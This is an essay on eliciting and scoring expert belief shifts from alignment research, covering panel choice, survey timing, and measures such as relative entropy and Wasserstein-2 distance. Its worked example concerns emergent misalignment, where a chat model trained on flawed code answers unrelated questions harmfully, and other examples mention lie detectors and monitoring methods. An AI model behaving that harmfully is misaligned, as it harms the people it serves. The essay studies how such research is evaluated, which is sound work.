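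People disagree about how much experimental results teach us about alignment. In a forum exchange, a machine-learning researcher predicted that a typical person at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would. MIRI is a non-profit that has long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to align. The researcher's example was whether larger models cope better or worse with inputs unlike their training data. He had expected them to cope worse, and he thought he had learned something from being wrong. Another participant answered that neither outcome was clearly relevant to alignment. On that view, a future AI's abilities will carry over to new situations anyway, and the danger is that its good behaviour won't.

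A defender of MIRI's position gave two separate reasons why its researchers might learn little from an experiment. Sometimes they are already confident of the result. At other times they can't predict it, but think that the finding won't carry over to much more capable systems. A survey before and after the study can't tell these reasons apart, but conditional questions can. Suppose two people both have a 60% credence in the target claim:

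| | Chance that the study finds X | Credence if it finds X | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the study is irrelevant | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Thinks the result is predictable | 90% | 62% | 42% |

Suppose a study finds X and two people each move by no more than two points, one because they found the result predictable and the other because they think the experiment is irrelevant. The first would have dropped 18 points if the result had gone the other way, so they accept that the experiment was a real test, while the second would have ignored any result. Asking people in advance how far each possible result would move them reveals this difference. It also stops them from deciding that an experiment was irrelevant only after it goes against them.

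This shows where people disagree, but not who is right. If half of a panel moves by 20 points and the other half doesn't move, nobody moved by the average of 10 points, so it's better to report the groups separately. Adding a question between the result and the target can also help. Both sides of the forum exchange might agree that the experiment bears on how next year's models will handle unfamiliar inputs, and disagree only about whether that matters for safety. McCaslin and colleagues offer a related measure, the *value of discrimination*, which estimates how much the answer to a question would shrink the disagreement between two people.

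Even then, a question may use concepts that one side rejects. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on comparing people's models of the world, points out that people often disagree because they see the world differently. Someone who doesn't think AI systems have "goals" in any useful sense can't give a meaningful credence about how many goals a network has. To avoid this, question writers can let each camp suggest questions and keep those that both can answer.

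### An example

Take emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects. Before a study of it, a panel could have answered these questions:

1. Result question: a team trains a named chat model on 5,000 pieces of code with security flaws, then gives it 50 fixed questions that have nothing to do with code, 20 times each. What percentage of the 1,000 answers will two outside graders both mark as hostile or harmful, using the attached rules?
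2. Target question: by the end of 2028, will Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI publicly report that a flaw in one narrow part of the training data made a model it had released behave harmfully on unrelated subjects? Three named researchers decide unclear cases.
3. Conditional question: what is your credence in the target if the result is 5% or more, and what is it if the result is below 5%?

The result question asks for a percentage, so it doesn't reveal whether the team found anything. The forum dispute over whether the models acted like cartoon villains or like something alien would need its own result question. The target question is weaker because the answer depends not only on how models learn but also on whether a company that notices the problem discloses it.

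Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the result will be 5% or more, and gives the target a 30% chance in that case and a 20% chance otherwise. By the conditional trees formula, this ten-point gap means the study would remove only about 1.2% of the forecaster's uncertainty about the target. That is slightly less than the reduction from the fifth-best extinction question in the trees project.

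## Choosing the panel, the timing and the form of the answers

How much a study seems to teach depends partly on who is on the panel, because the same result can surprise one group and not another. Otis, an economist who helped develop the Social Science Prediction Platform, describes forecasts that Kate Casey and colleagues collected about the long-run effects of a community development programme in Sierra Leone. Sierra Leoneans generally overestimated the effects, while academics in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, underestimated them. The results gave the two groups reason to revise their forecasts in opposite directions, so a survey that pooled them might have found little change on average.

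### Whose ignorance counts

The authors' closest peers know best what earlier alignment work has shown, so if their beliefs move, the study has probably added something. But there may be only a dozen of them, and some will be the authors' friends or rivals or will have already heard the result. Alignment researchers as a whole are a larger group and less likely to know the authors or the result, but someone who has never thought about lie detectors can learn a lot from a paper in which specialists would find nothing new. This problem is worse with a panel of funders. Still, a funder that wants to know whether a paper should change its grants has good reason to ask its own staff.

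Skilled forecasters are useful for comparison, but few people will act on a superforecaster's views about alignment, and superforecasters' gaps in knowledge differ from the field's.

If the aim is to measure what the field learned, the panel should mostly be people who work on the target question but had no part in the study. Funders and forecasters can answer the same survey, as long as the report gives their answers separately.

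### Are experts better at forecasting results?

The largest body of evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. The platform reports more than 4,700 forecasters.

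On average, people overestimated the size of the effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. Some people and a paid panel of regular forecasters did consistently well across studies, while other repeat forecasters were no better than average.

More confident people were less accurate, which Vivalt (2025) attributes to particular forecasters who are overconfident. Vivalt notes that most earlier research found otherwise. For example, *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) found that confidence was a modest sign of accuracy, especially among non-experts. Because the evidence is mixed, it seems unwise to give confident panel members more weight.

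The overestimation matters more for measuring belief shifts. If a panel expects every new method to work better than it does, part of its surprise at each result will come from its own optimism. Asking the same panel about several papers helps, because its optimism affects all its predictions. The experiments were in social science, and alignment researchers may be less optimistic, but the panel in the biology trial also overestimated both success rates.

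In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (March 2026), Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues also found that economists who specialised in education were little or no better than other economists at predicting the results of a survey about school spending. They asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of German adults to make predictions. Among survey respondents who received no information about current spending, 77% wanted it to rise. The economists had predicted 65% on average and the other adults 47%.

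Grewenig and colleagues also told about 1,000 of the adults that 78% of people had supported more spending in a similar survey in 2019. That was almost exactly the right answer, but these adults predicted only 53% on average, six points more than people who hadn't seen the figure. The 2019 survey would look nearly useless if it were judged only by how much it shifted beliefs. A small shift can mean that a study contained little new information, or that the panel ignored what it was shown.

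Other evidence is more favorable to specialists. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted social trends. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of the public, but scientists with expertise in the topic were more accurate. DellaVigna and Pope found that 208 academic experts predicted the sizes of 15 effects better than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the effects.

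Accuracy shouldn't decide who is on the panel, because the prior is supposed to record what the field believed, including its mistakes. If alignment researchers were badly wrong about something and superforecasters were right, a panel of superforecasters would miss most of what the field had to learn.

### How many people to ask

One expert's forecast isn't enough. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments. Only 65% of individual experts correctly picked which of two policies would work better, when guessing would give 50%.

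Averages become stable with fairly few people. In a pilot for the platform, DellaVigna and colleagues collected forecasts from 106 people and concluded that 15 to 30 would be enough for similar projects. Credences on a disputed target question may need more people. If the credences have a standard deviation of 25 points, their average has a margin of error of about 10 points either way with 25 people and about 5 points with 100.

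Adding people to a panel doesn't remove the errors they share. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that a randomly chosen forecaster in a set of contests was off by about 22%, and that the mean or median of everyone's forecasts was still off by 20%.

People will also answer only so many surveys. If the foundation with forty papers asks the same 50 researchers about all of them, before and after, at ten minutes a survey, each researcher will spend more than 13 hours on it. If it instead recruits 100 researchers and randomly gives each of them eight papers, every paper still gets 20 respondents and nobody spends more than three hours.

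### When to ask

It's safest to collect priors before the study runs, because there is no result to leak. The forecasts can also improve the design, for example by showing that the sample is too small to detect the effect people expect. But research plans change, and a forecast about an experiment the team never ran can't be compared with a result.

Asking after the team has its results but before it publishes them avoids this problem, because the questions can match what the team did. DellaVigna and Vivalt did something similar with their own paper, *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025). They invited predictions until 8 August 2025, when they already had results from the 66 projects, and released the paper that November. Results can spread before publication through talks, drafts and group chats, so the survey should ask whether people have heard anything about the result, and the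 analysis should set aside those who have.

The invitation can itself be a clue. Imagine that research teams survey people after 80% of their positive results but only 40% of their null results. A forecaster who thought a positive result was 50% likely should raise that to 67% on receiving the invitation:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

Some of the learning has then happened before anyone measures the prior. The solution is to decide which studies get a survey before their results exist. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post a survey on the platform once it has accepted their study based on its design. The Russell Sage and Sloan foundations invite researchers to post one when they win a grant. A funder of alignment research could require a survey for every grant.

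The second survey could come immediately after people see the result or some weeks later. Asking immediately leaves no time for other news to affect their beliefs, but some of the change may not last. Economists often run *information-provision experiments*, which give people a fact and measure how their beliefs change. In one, Roth and Wohlfart showed people a professional forecast of the chance of a recession. People moved about 32% of the way towards the forecast at first, but were only 13% of the way there two weeks later.

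Waiting also gives beliefs time to change for reasons unrelated to the paper. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. At that rate, a panel's answer would move by about three years between surveys three months apart, even if nobody read the paper. It's best to ask immediately and again about a month later.

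Panel members shouldn't see each other's answers until they have given their final ones. The Unjournal's *Aggregated Results* page describes one example, a March 2026 workshop on measuring wellbeing whose organisers asked for beliefs before and after the discussion and planned to publish the combined answers only after the workshop.

### The same people twice, or two groups

There are two basic ways to measure a shift. The organiser can ask the same people before and after they see the result, or show the result to a random half of the panel, ask everyone once, and compare the two halves' answers.

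With two groups, nobody has a first answer to defend or copy. But people's opinions already differ a lot, which hides the effect of the study. Suppose credences have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correlation between a person's first and second answers is 0.8. Asking 50 people twice measures the average shift to within about 4 points. Two groups would need 500 people in total for the same precision, and few alignment papers could attract that many.

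Asking the same people twice has several risks. They may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or guess that the organiser wants their beliefs to change and answer accordingly. Some will drop out, as 12 of the 77 people on the biology trial's panel did. The evidence on the first risk is fairly reassuring. Roth and Wohlfart found that asking people for their priors didn't significantly change how much they learned, and Clifford and colleagues found little bias from it in experiments on political attitudes. Experiments that told people what the researchers hoped to see have also found only moderate effects. But the participants in these experiments usually didn't know the researchers. An alignment researcher who knows the authors, or who has publicly bet against their theory, has more reason to distort their answers.

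Asking people for a prior can also change how they read the evidence. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, showed people scatterplots, some with misleading patterns that arose by chance. Some participants first drew the relationship they expected to see. They reached 21% more correct conclusions and made 12% fewer false discoveries than the others. This is good for the panel, but the panel may then draw conclusions from a paper more carefully than its ordinary readers do.

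The best design for a small field combines both approaches by adding the control group that the biology trial's panel lacked. Everyone gives a prior, and then a random half answers again before seeing the result. If a funder has two papers on unrelated questions, it can show each half a different paper and ask everyone about both. Each half is then the other's control group, and everyone learns something from taking part.

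### Credences, ranges and distributions

For a yes-or-no question, one credence is enough to describe a person's belief. For a quantity, such as the share of lies a detector catches, a single best guess leaves out how sure the person is. That matters because it determines how far they ought to move. If a person's uncertainty and the study's error both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + k\,(Y - \mu), \qquad k = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + s^2}$$

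Here μ is the person's best guess, v is the standard deviation of their belief, Y is the study's result and s is its standard error. Suppose two researchers both expect a detector to catch 60% of lies, and a study with a standard error of 10 points finds that it catches 80%. If the first researcher's standard deviation is 5 points and the second's is 20, the first should move to 64% and the second to 76%. A 4-point move would be right for the first researcher but too small for the second, so we need to know v to judge it.

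Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller (2021), in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, tested five ways of asking for a full distribution. They showed about 3,600 people the results of 100 invented elections in quick succession, then asked what result to expect. Because they had chosen the true distribution, they could check which format recovered it best. A set of five questions by the economist Charles Manski performed well. Respondents give the most likely value, a low value and a high value, then the chance that the truth is below the low value and the chance that it is above the high one. Another format, in which people place 100 balls into bins that each cover a range of values, is easier to understand but harder to build.

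Details of the form can also change the answers. In the platform's pilot, DellaVigna and colleagues gave some people a slider that went up to an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and others one that went up to 1.0. The average forecast was 0.12 with the short slider and 0.21 with the long one. Using familiar units instead of standard deviations made no difference, and neither did typing a number instead of moving a slider. Typing is probably better for alignment, where a forecaster may want to enter a number as small as 0.3%.

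Some people have no prior until the survey asks for one. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,017 US households for *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* and found that only 60% already had even a rough expectation about inflation, and only 30% had one about the central bank's interest rate. In an experiment on stock returns, an irrelevant number in the instructions changed the answers of people without an earlier expectation nearly twice as much as other people's answers. People without an earlier expectation also changed their answers more after seeing an expert forecast of inflation, but more of their change had faded two or three days later.

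A panel full of people who had no expectation before the survey would make almost any paper look instructive. Alignment researchers have presumably thought more about alignment than households have about interest rates, but probably not about every narrow claim in every paper. Andre and colleagues identify people without a prior expectation by asking, right after the forecast, whether they had one before the survey. The question takes a few seconds and lets the organiser report the two groups separately.

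### How policymakers and researchers update

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, most of them at development workshops. Each person gave a full probability distribution over the possible effects of a programme before and after seeing results from studies of it. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how large and how precise the results were.

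The policymakers initially expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville estimate that these biases could make people expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone with the same prior who followed Bayes' rule. Participants' 95% ranges were 31% narrower than they should have been. The three groups didn't differ significantly in these biases, so a panel of researchers may well have them too.

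Raw belief shifts therefore overstate the value of small, noisy studies and understate that of large, precise ones. The organiser can help by reporting the sample size, since people responded more sensibly to precision when they saw it instead of the equivalent confidence interval. For an alignment paper, the summary should state how many models and prompts the team tested.

These findings come from people who had time to answer during workshop breaks. At the main workshops, 162 of 526 eligible people completed the survey.

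### Combining the answers

A *consensus prior* is one distribution that represents what the research community believed before the study. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest choices are the mean and the median, which can differ by a large factor when the risk is small. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 4.3%. The 20% answer accounts for most of the mean, but the median would be the same if that answer were 2%. It's sensible to report both, and to choose the main one before seeing any answers.

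When the answer is a quantity, the organiser can preserve disagreement by averaging the probabilities that people give to each range of values. If half of the panel expects a detector to catch about 20% of lies and the other half expects about 80%, the average of their best guesses is 50%, which nobody expects, but the averaged probabilities have peaks near 20% and 80%.

DellaVigna and Vivalt improve forecasts by shrinking them to correct for optimism and by giving more weight to forecasters with a good record. Both adjustments make sense for predicting a result or planning a sample size, but a consensus prior should leave the optimism in, because it was part of what the field believed.

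### Standing panels

Recruiting a new panel for every paper is slow. The Social Science Prediction Platform instead pays a regular panel, and its surveys typically get about 50 responses. Regular members also build up a track record as forecasters. To appear in the platform's accuracy ranking, a person needs at least ten numeric forecasts with known results from at least five studies.

The closest equivalent for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks a group of experts about AI's progress and its effects on society. If an important paper appears without warning, the last survey before it could provide a dated prior that nobody could collect afterwards. This only works if the panel has already answered a question close to the paper's target question, so alignment funders would have to suggest such questions early.

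The questions also have to keep the same wording for years. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same milestone differently can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the shift between the two surveys of AI researchers. They add that few long-range AI forecasts have resolved. A standing panel can therefore record what experts believed and when, but there is not yet enough evidence to tell whose long-range beliefs deserve the most weight.

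### A schedule for one paper

For the study of emergent misalignment from the previous section, an organiser who wants answers from 60 alignment researchers would need to invite almost 200, assuming the response rate from Vivalt and Coville's workshops.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Week 0 | The team fixes its design. The organiser fixes the questions, the scoring formula and the rule for combining answers. |
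| Weeks 1–2 | The panel reads a one-page description and answers the result, target and conditional questions. Members say whether they already had a view. A third party stores the answers. |
| Weeks 3–10 | The team runs the study and shares nothing outside the project. |
| Week 11 | Everyone says whether they have heard the result. A random half answers the target question again and then sees the result. The other half sees the result first and then answers. |
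| Week 12 | The team publishes the paper. |
| Week 16 | Everyone answers the target question again and names anything else that changed their mind. Only then does the organiser publish the forecasts. |

Under the same assumptions as before, comparing the two halves in week 11 would measure the average effect of the result to within about 8 points. That may be too imprecise, because the forecaster in the earlier example, who started at 25% on the target question, would move only 5 points in either direction. Measuring the effect to within 5 points would take about 150 people. If the organiser can't find that many, it would be better to add a question closer to the experiment, such as whether the same thing will happen in a larger model, because the result should change people's answers to that question more.

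## Scoring the change in belief

The same answers can make a paper look important or trivial depending on the scoring formula, so the organiser has to choose the formula before seeing any answers. In the formulas for yes-or-no claims, q is a person's credence before they see the result and p is their credence afterwards.

### Yes-or-no claims

| Measure | Formula | From 20% to 80% | From 0.3% to 0.2% |
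|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shift | $\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Squared shift | $(p-q)^2$ | 0.36 | 0.000001 |
| Relative entropy | $p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ | 1.2 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| Log-odds shift | $\left\lvert\log_2\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}\right\rvert$ | 4.0 | 0.59 |

The absolute shift is the easiest to understand, but when shifts from several papers are added up, the total can depend on the order in which the papers come out. Suppose a researcher gives a claim 50%. One study will settle the claim, and a weaker one will move the researcher to either 25% or 75%. If the decisive study comes out first, the researcher moves 50 points and the weaker study changes nothing. If the weaker study comes out first, the researcher moves 25 points, and the decisive study then moves them another 37.5 points on average. The average total is then 62.5 points instead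 of 50, though the researcher ends up knowing the same thing. The squared shifts, with probabilities written from 0 to 1, add up to 0.25 on average in either order.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) explains this difference. It calls a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some decision. It proves that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties: it is zero if beliefs don't change, it is never negative, and its average total doesn't depend on the order of the news. The squared shift and relative entropy have all three. The absolute shift does not, and neither does any other measure that is a true distance in the mathematical sense. Valid measures are also the only payment schemes that never give people a reason to delay revealing what they know. A funder that paid for each point of absolute shift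 would pay more, on average, to a team that released its weak results first.

The squared shift and relative entropy differ mainly near 0% and 100%. Moving from 50% to 60% and moving from 1% to 11% both give a squared shift of 0.01. Relative entropy gives 0.03 bits for the first move and 0.24 for the second. This seems more sensible, because in the second move a claim that looked almost impossible has become plausible.

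Relative entropy is infinite if someone says 0% and then changes their mind. It also depends on the direction of the change. Going from 50% to 99% scores 0.92 bits, while going from 99% to 50% scores 2.33 bits. A few overconfident people can therefore dominate a panel's average. The organiser can limit this by counting every answer below 1% as 1% and every answer above 99% as 99%. On a question about rare catastrophes, though, most answers would be below 1%, so this would erase the differences between them.

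### Rare catastrophes

After the biology trial, the panel's median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A move from 20% to 80% is more than 4,000 times larger by relative entropy and 360,000 times larger by squared shift. Yet the panel's median estimate fell by a third, which would matter a great deal to anyone selling insurance against outbreaks.

These scores are tiny because they average over many possible decisions, very few of which depend on a risk this small. Frankel and Kamenica start with the simplest kind of decision, in which someone acts if their credence is above a cut-off r. News has value only if it moves the person across the cut-off, and its value is then the distance from the cut-off to the new credence. If the cut-off is 50%, going from 49% to 90% is worth 0.4, but going from 51% to 90% is worth nothing. The squared shift is proportional to the average of these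 values when all cut-offs count equally, and only one cut-off in a thousand lies between 0.2% and 0.3%. Relative entropy gives more weight to cut-offs near 0% and 100%, but it still averages over all of them.

For a catastrophe, the decisions that matter have very low cut-offs. Suppose an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage and a government can prevent it for $2.5 billion. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 0.25%. A government that believed 0.3% would buy it, and one that then moved to 0.2% would not. If L is the size of the loss and r is between p and q, the *decision value* of the news is

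$$V = L\,\lvert p - r\rvert$$

Here that is $1 trillion × 0.05%, or $500 million, assuming 0.2% is the better estimate. So a shift of 0.0003 bits can be worth far more than the $1.9 million the trial cost. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues similarly that even modest gains in information from forecasting research in general would have massive expected value in lives saved.

The weakness of decision value is that it depends on which decision someone chooses. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, the government would buy it at either 0.3% or 0.2%, so the same shift would be worth nothing. An organiser who picks the cut-off after seeing the answers can get almost any score.

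The log-odds shift counts how many times the odds of the claim doubled or halved, and calculating it doesn't require a decision. Under Bayes' rule, the shift depends only on how much more likely the result was if the claim is true than if it is false. The study of the lie detector had an 80% chance of success if the claim was true and a 20% chance otherwise. Success should therefore multiply anyone's odds by four, a log-odds shift of 2, whether they started at 30% or 0.3%. On this scale, the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is as large as a fall from 50% to 40%.

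The log-odds shift is a good measure of how strong people thought the evidence was, but a poor measure of how much their view of the world changed. Someone who goes from one in a million to one in two million gets a score of 1, though few people can tell those two beliefs apart. Such changes could make up most of a panel's average.

Another option is to divide the score in bits by the forecaster's total uncertainty, as McCaslin and colleagues did. Their example is a forecaster who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance. No question can score highly in bits for this person, because their future credences have to average out to the present one, which leaves at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that anything will ever raise their credence to 0.1%. A 0.3% credence has 0.029 bits of uncertainty, and the panel's shift was about 0.9% of that. The method works best for averages over possible answers,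 because a single shift can exceed 100%. For example, moving from 20% to 80% scores 166%.

For a rare risk, it seems best to report both credences along with the log-odds shift, and to add the decision value if a funder or company has stated its cut-off in advance.

### Quantities

If the question is how many percentage points a training method takes off a model's rate of lying, each person's belief is a whole distribution, and both its centre and its width can change. Mikhaeil and Green (2025), in *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, recommend the *Wasserstein-2 distance*. To calculate it, take the prior's value and the posterior's value at each percentile, square the differences, average them, and take the square root:

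$$W_2 = \sqrt{\int_0^1 \left(F^{-1}(t) - G^{-1}(t)\right)^2 dt}$$

F⁻¹(t) is the value at percentile t of the prior, and G⁻¹(t) is the same for the posterior. If both are normal distributions (bell curves), with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the formula becomes

$$W_2 = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_0)^2}$$

Mikhaeil and Green work through four cases that all start from N(0,10), a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The table gives relative entropy and Lindley's measure in bits.

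| Posterior | Change in mean | Change in standard deviation | Wasserstein-2 | Relative entropy | Lindley's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,5) | 3 | 5 | 5.8 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| N(5,5) | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| N(5,2.5) | 5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| N(0,1) | 0 | 9 | 9.0 | 2.61 | 3.3 |

In the last case, the panel's best guess was zero both before and after the study. The study still scores as high as any of the others because the panel was very uncertain beforehand. It thought the training method might easily cut or raise lying by 20 points. Afterwards, it was fairly sure the effect was within 2 points of zero. The score would have been much lower if the panel had already been confident, because the distance can't exceed the prior's standard deviation when the mean stays the same and uncertainty falls.

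A study can also score by making people less certain, for instance by revealing that earlier data were fraudulent.

Mikhaeil and Green apply the measure to an experiment in New York that gave immigrants vouchers for the citizenship application fee. The experiment estimated that citizenship raised income by 0.074 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.121, which is not statistically significant. Earlier studies had suggested a larger effect. The result moves a prior of N(0.3,0.3) to a posterior of N(0.11,0.11). The distance between them is 0.27, or 90% of the prior's standard deviation.

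Mikhaeil and Green chose that prior from their reading of the literature, rather than asking a panel for it, and calculated the posterior with Bayes' rule. In an early presentation of their review, Evans and colleagues reported that virtually no paper compares beliefs from before and after a result, even among the 104 that collected forecasts. They point out that a calculated posterior shows how far people should have changed their beliefs, while a reported one shows how far they did.

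A paper's score depends heavily on the prior, and a panel that overstates its initial uncertainty can double it. If the panel in the last row of the table had started from N(0,20), the same study would have left it with almost the same posterior, but the distance would have been 19 instead of 9.

A study's score also depends on when it comes in the sequence. Mikhaeil and Green consider four experiments on whether lawn signs win votes, starting from a prior of N(0,5) in percentage points. The first experiment scores 4.0, and the other three score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3. The third was the most precise, with a standard error about half that of the first, and would have scored about 4.5 if it had come first. A funder comparing papers should therefore not conclude from its score that the first paper on a subject was the best one. The four scores also add up to 5.4, more than the distance of 4.6 from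 the original prior to the final posterior, because the estimates went up and down along the way.

The Wasserstein-2 distance has the same units as the quantity being estimated. This makes a single score easy to interpret, but a 9-point change in a rate of lying can't be compared directly with a 9-month change in a forecast date. Mikhaeil and Green suggest comparing studies only within a subject, or dividing the distance by the prior's standard deviation. They also acknowledge that the distance doesn't measure whether the question matters. Its importance has to be judged when choosing the target question.

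Relative entropy has no units. For normal distributions it is

$$D = \log_2\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + \sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2}{2\,\sigma_0^2\,\ln 2}$$

Relative entropy depends on proportional changes, so cutting the standard deviation from 10 to 1 counts the same as cutting it from 1 to 0.1. That is why N(0,1) scores well above N(5,2.5) in the table, although their Wasserstein distances are equal. Mikhaeil and Green sum the relative entropy in both directions, which widens the gap to 49 against 9.

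Relative entropy works badly when people state their beliefs by placing 100 balls into bins. If someone leaves a bin empty and later puts one ball in it, the score is infinite. Relative entropy also ignores how far apart the bins are, so moving ten balls to the neighbouring bin can count as much as moving them to the other end of the scale. The Wasserstein-2 distance has neither problem, so it's the better default for a panel's answers about quantities.

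It fails Frankel and Kamenica's test because it is a true distance. Mikhaeil and Green defend it with a weaker guarantee. If two beliefs are close enough, people who hold them will expect nearly the same costs and benefits from each of a wide range of decisions. So a very low score is good evidence that a study should change few choices, but a high score doesn't prove that it should change any.

### Less uncertain, or just different?

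Lindley's measure is the fall in a person's uncertainty, H(q) − H(p), where

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

H is called *entropy*. It is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Someone who moves from 20% to 80% gets a score of zero, because they are exactly as uncertain as before, only about the opposite conclusion. For normal distributions, Lindley's measure is the logarithm of σ₀/σ₁, so it ignores the mean completely. (Mikhaeil and Green print this formula with the sign reversed, and one of their tables has the wrong squared change in the mean and the wrong sum for the N(3,5) case, though the final distance of 5.8 is right.)

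Before a study, the organiser can use either Lindley's measure or relative entropy, because both give the same expected score. When the lie detector worked, the researcher went from 30% to 63%, which is closer to 50%, so Lindley's measure gives −0.07 bits. Failure would have given 0.42 bits. Weighted by their chances of 38% and 62%, these average 0.24. Relative entropy gives 0.34 bits for success and 0.17 for failure, which also average 0.24. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the two averages are always equal. After the study, there is only one result to score, and the two measures can differ on whether anyone learned anything. Relative entropy measures how much the researcher's belief changed.

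An advantage of Lindley's measure is that the scores for successive changes in belief add up exactly to the score for the overall change. Suppose a paper raises a panel's credence that a monitoring method works from 20% to 80%. Another team's paper then reports a bug in the code, and the panel goes back to 20%. The two papers total 2.4 bits by relative entropy but zero by Lindley's measure.

Mikhaeil and Green prefer to count both changes. They argue that every change of belief is a kind of learning, and that Lindley's approach assumes each study brings people closer to the truth, which nobody can know at the time. Counting both is a reasonable way to describe what happened to the panel, but a funder might object to giving equal credit to a mistake and its correction.

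The physicist Bruce Knuteson proposed a measure that avoids this, although it started out as something simpler. Knuteson (2007), in *A Quantitative Measure of Experimental Scientific Merit*, argued that stapling two papers together shouldn't change their total merit, which is why the formula needs a logarithm. If an experiment settles its question, its merit is

$$-\log_{10} P(\text{result})$$

Knuteson estimated that physicists were 95% sure that the Higgs boson existed, so finding it would have a merit of only 0.02, compared with 1.3 for ruling it out. For results that change the probabilities without settling the question, merit is the relative entropy, calculated with base-10 logarithms.

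Finding the Higgs got a low score partly because Knuteson considered only whether the particle existed, so a Higgs with a mass of 115 units counted as the same discovery as one with a mass of 160. The Wasserstein-2 distance, applied to beliefs about the mass, could have given a precise measurement a high score even though physicists expected the particle to exist.

Knuteson (2009), in *A Quantitative Measure of Theoretical Scientific Merit*, extended the idea to theory and weighted the score by what people believe today:

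$$\text{merit} = \sum_j P(y_j \mid \text{now})\,\log_{10}\frac{P(y_j \mid \text{after the paper})}{P(y_j \mid \text{before the paper})}$$

The y's are the competing answers to a question. As an example, Knuteson supposes that physicists would have given general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ in 1905, 2% in 1917 after Einstein's papers, and 90% in 1919 after Eddington's expedition measured how the sun bends starlight. Einstein's papers had a merit of 0.2 in 1917. By 1919 their merit had risen to 7.5, because people now believed the theory they presented. Eddington's measurement had a merit of 1.4, which added to the papers' 7.5 gives the merit of the whole change since 1905.

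In the monitoring example, once the panel is back at 20%, Knuteson's 2009 formula gives −1.2 bits to the paper with the bug and +1.2 bits to the correction. It seems the best measure for looking back after several years, because no other measure here takes credit away from a persuasive paper that turned out to be wrong. It relies on current beliefs being better than the old ones, and the score needs updating whenever current beliefs change.

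The score can also be very sensitive to guesses about the past, since nobody surveyed physicists in 1905. If their credence in general relativity had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, Einstein's score in 1919 would fall from 7.5 to about 3.0, or from five times Eddington's to twice Eddington's. Einstein stays ahead, which fits Knuteson's claim that such conclusions survive reasonable changes in the estimates, but the size of the lead depends mostly on Knuteson's guess. Dated priors from a real panel would remove much of this problem.

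### Testing a result against the forecast

A study normally tests whether its estimate differs from zero. Evans and colleagues propose testing whether it differs from the average forecast instead:

$$t = \frac{\text{estimate} - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + s_m^2}}$$

Here m is the mean forecast, s is the study's standard error and s_m is the standard error of the mean forecast. A simpler version treats the mean forecast as exact by setting s_m to zero. Across the reviewed studies, results differed from the mean forecast by a statistically significant amount more often than they differed from zero.

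The biology trial shows why this helps with null results. The group with AI did 1.4 points worse than the group without it, with a standard error of about 3.8 points. That difference is only 0.4 standard errors from zero, but 4.3 from the 15-point advantage that the panel's median forecasts implied.

This test needs only one survey, so it takes the least effort of the methods here. But it measures surprise, and a surprising result may not change beliefs much. The trial's surprising result barely changed the panel's view of outbreak risk. In a very large study, the difference between the result and the forecast can also be statistically significant even when the forecast was nearly right.

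The optimism that DellaVigna and Vivalt found among forecasters is another problem, because it will often make a null result look surprising for reasons that have little to do with the study. Researchers may also be more likely to ask for forecasts when they have a null result to explain. In their early data, Evans and colleagues found that many teams collected forecasts after seeing their results, and that effects clustered more tightly around zero when a team hadn't registered its plans before seeing the results. They suggest that forecasters fail to allow for this, which would make the null results look more surprising than they should.

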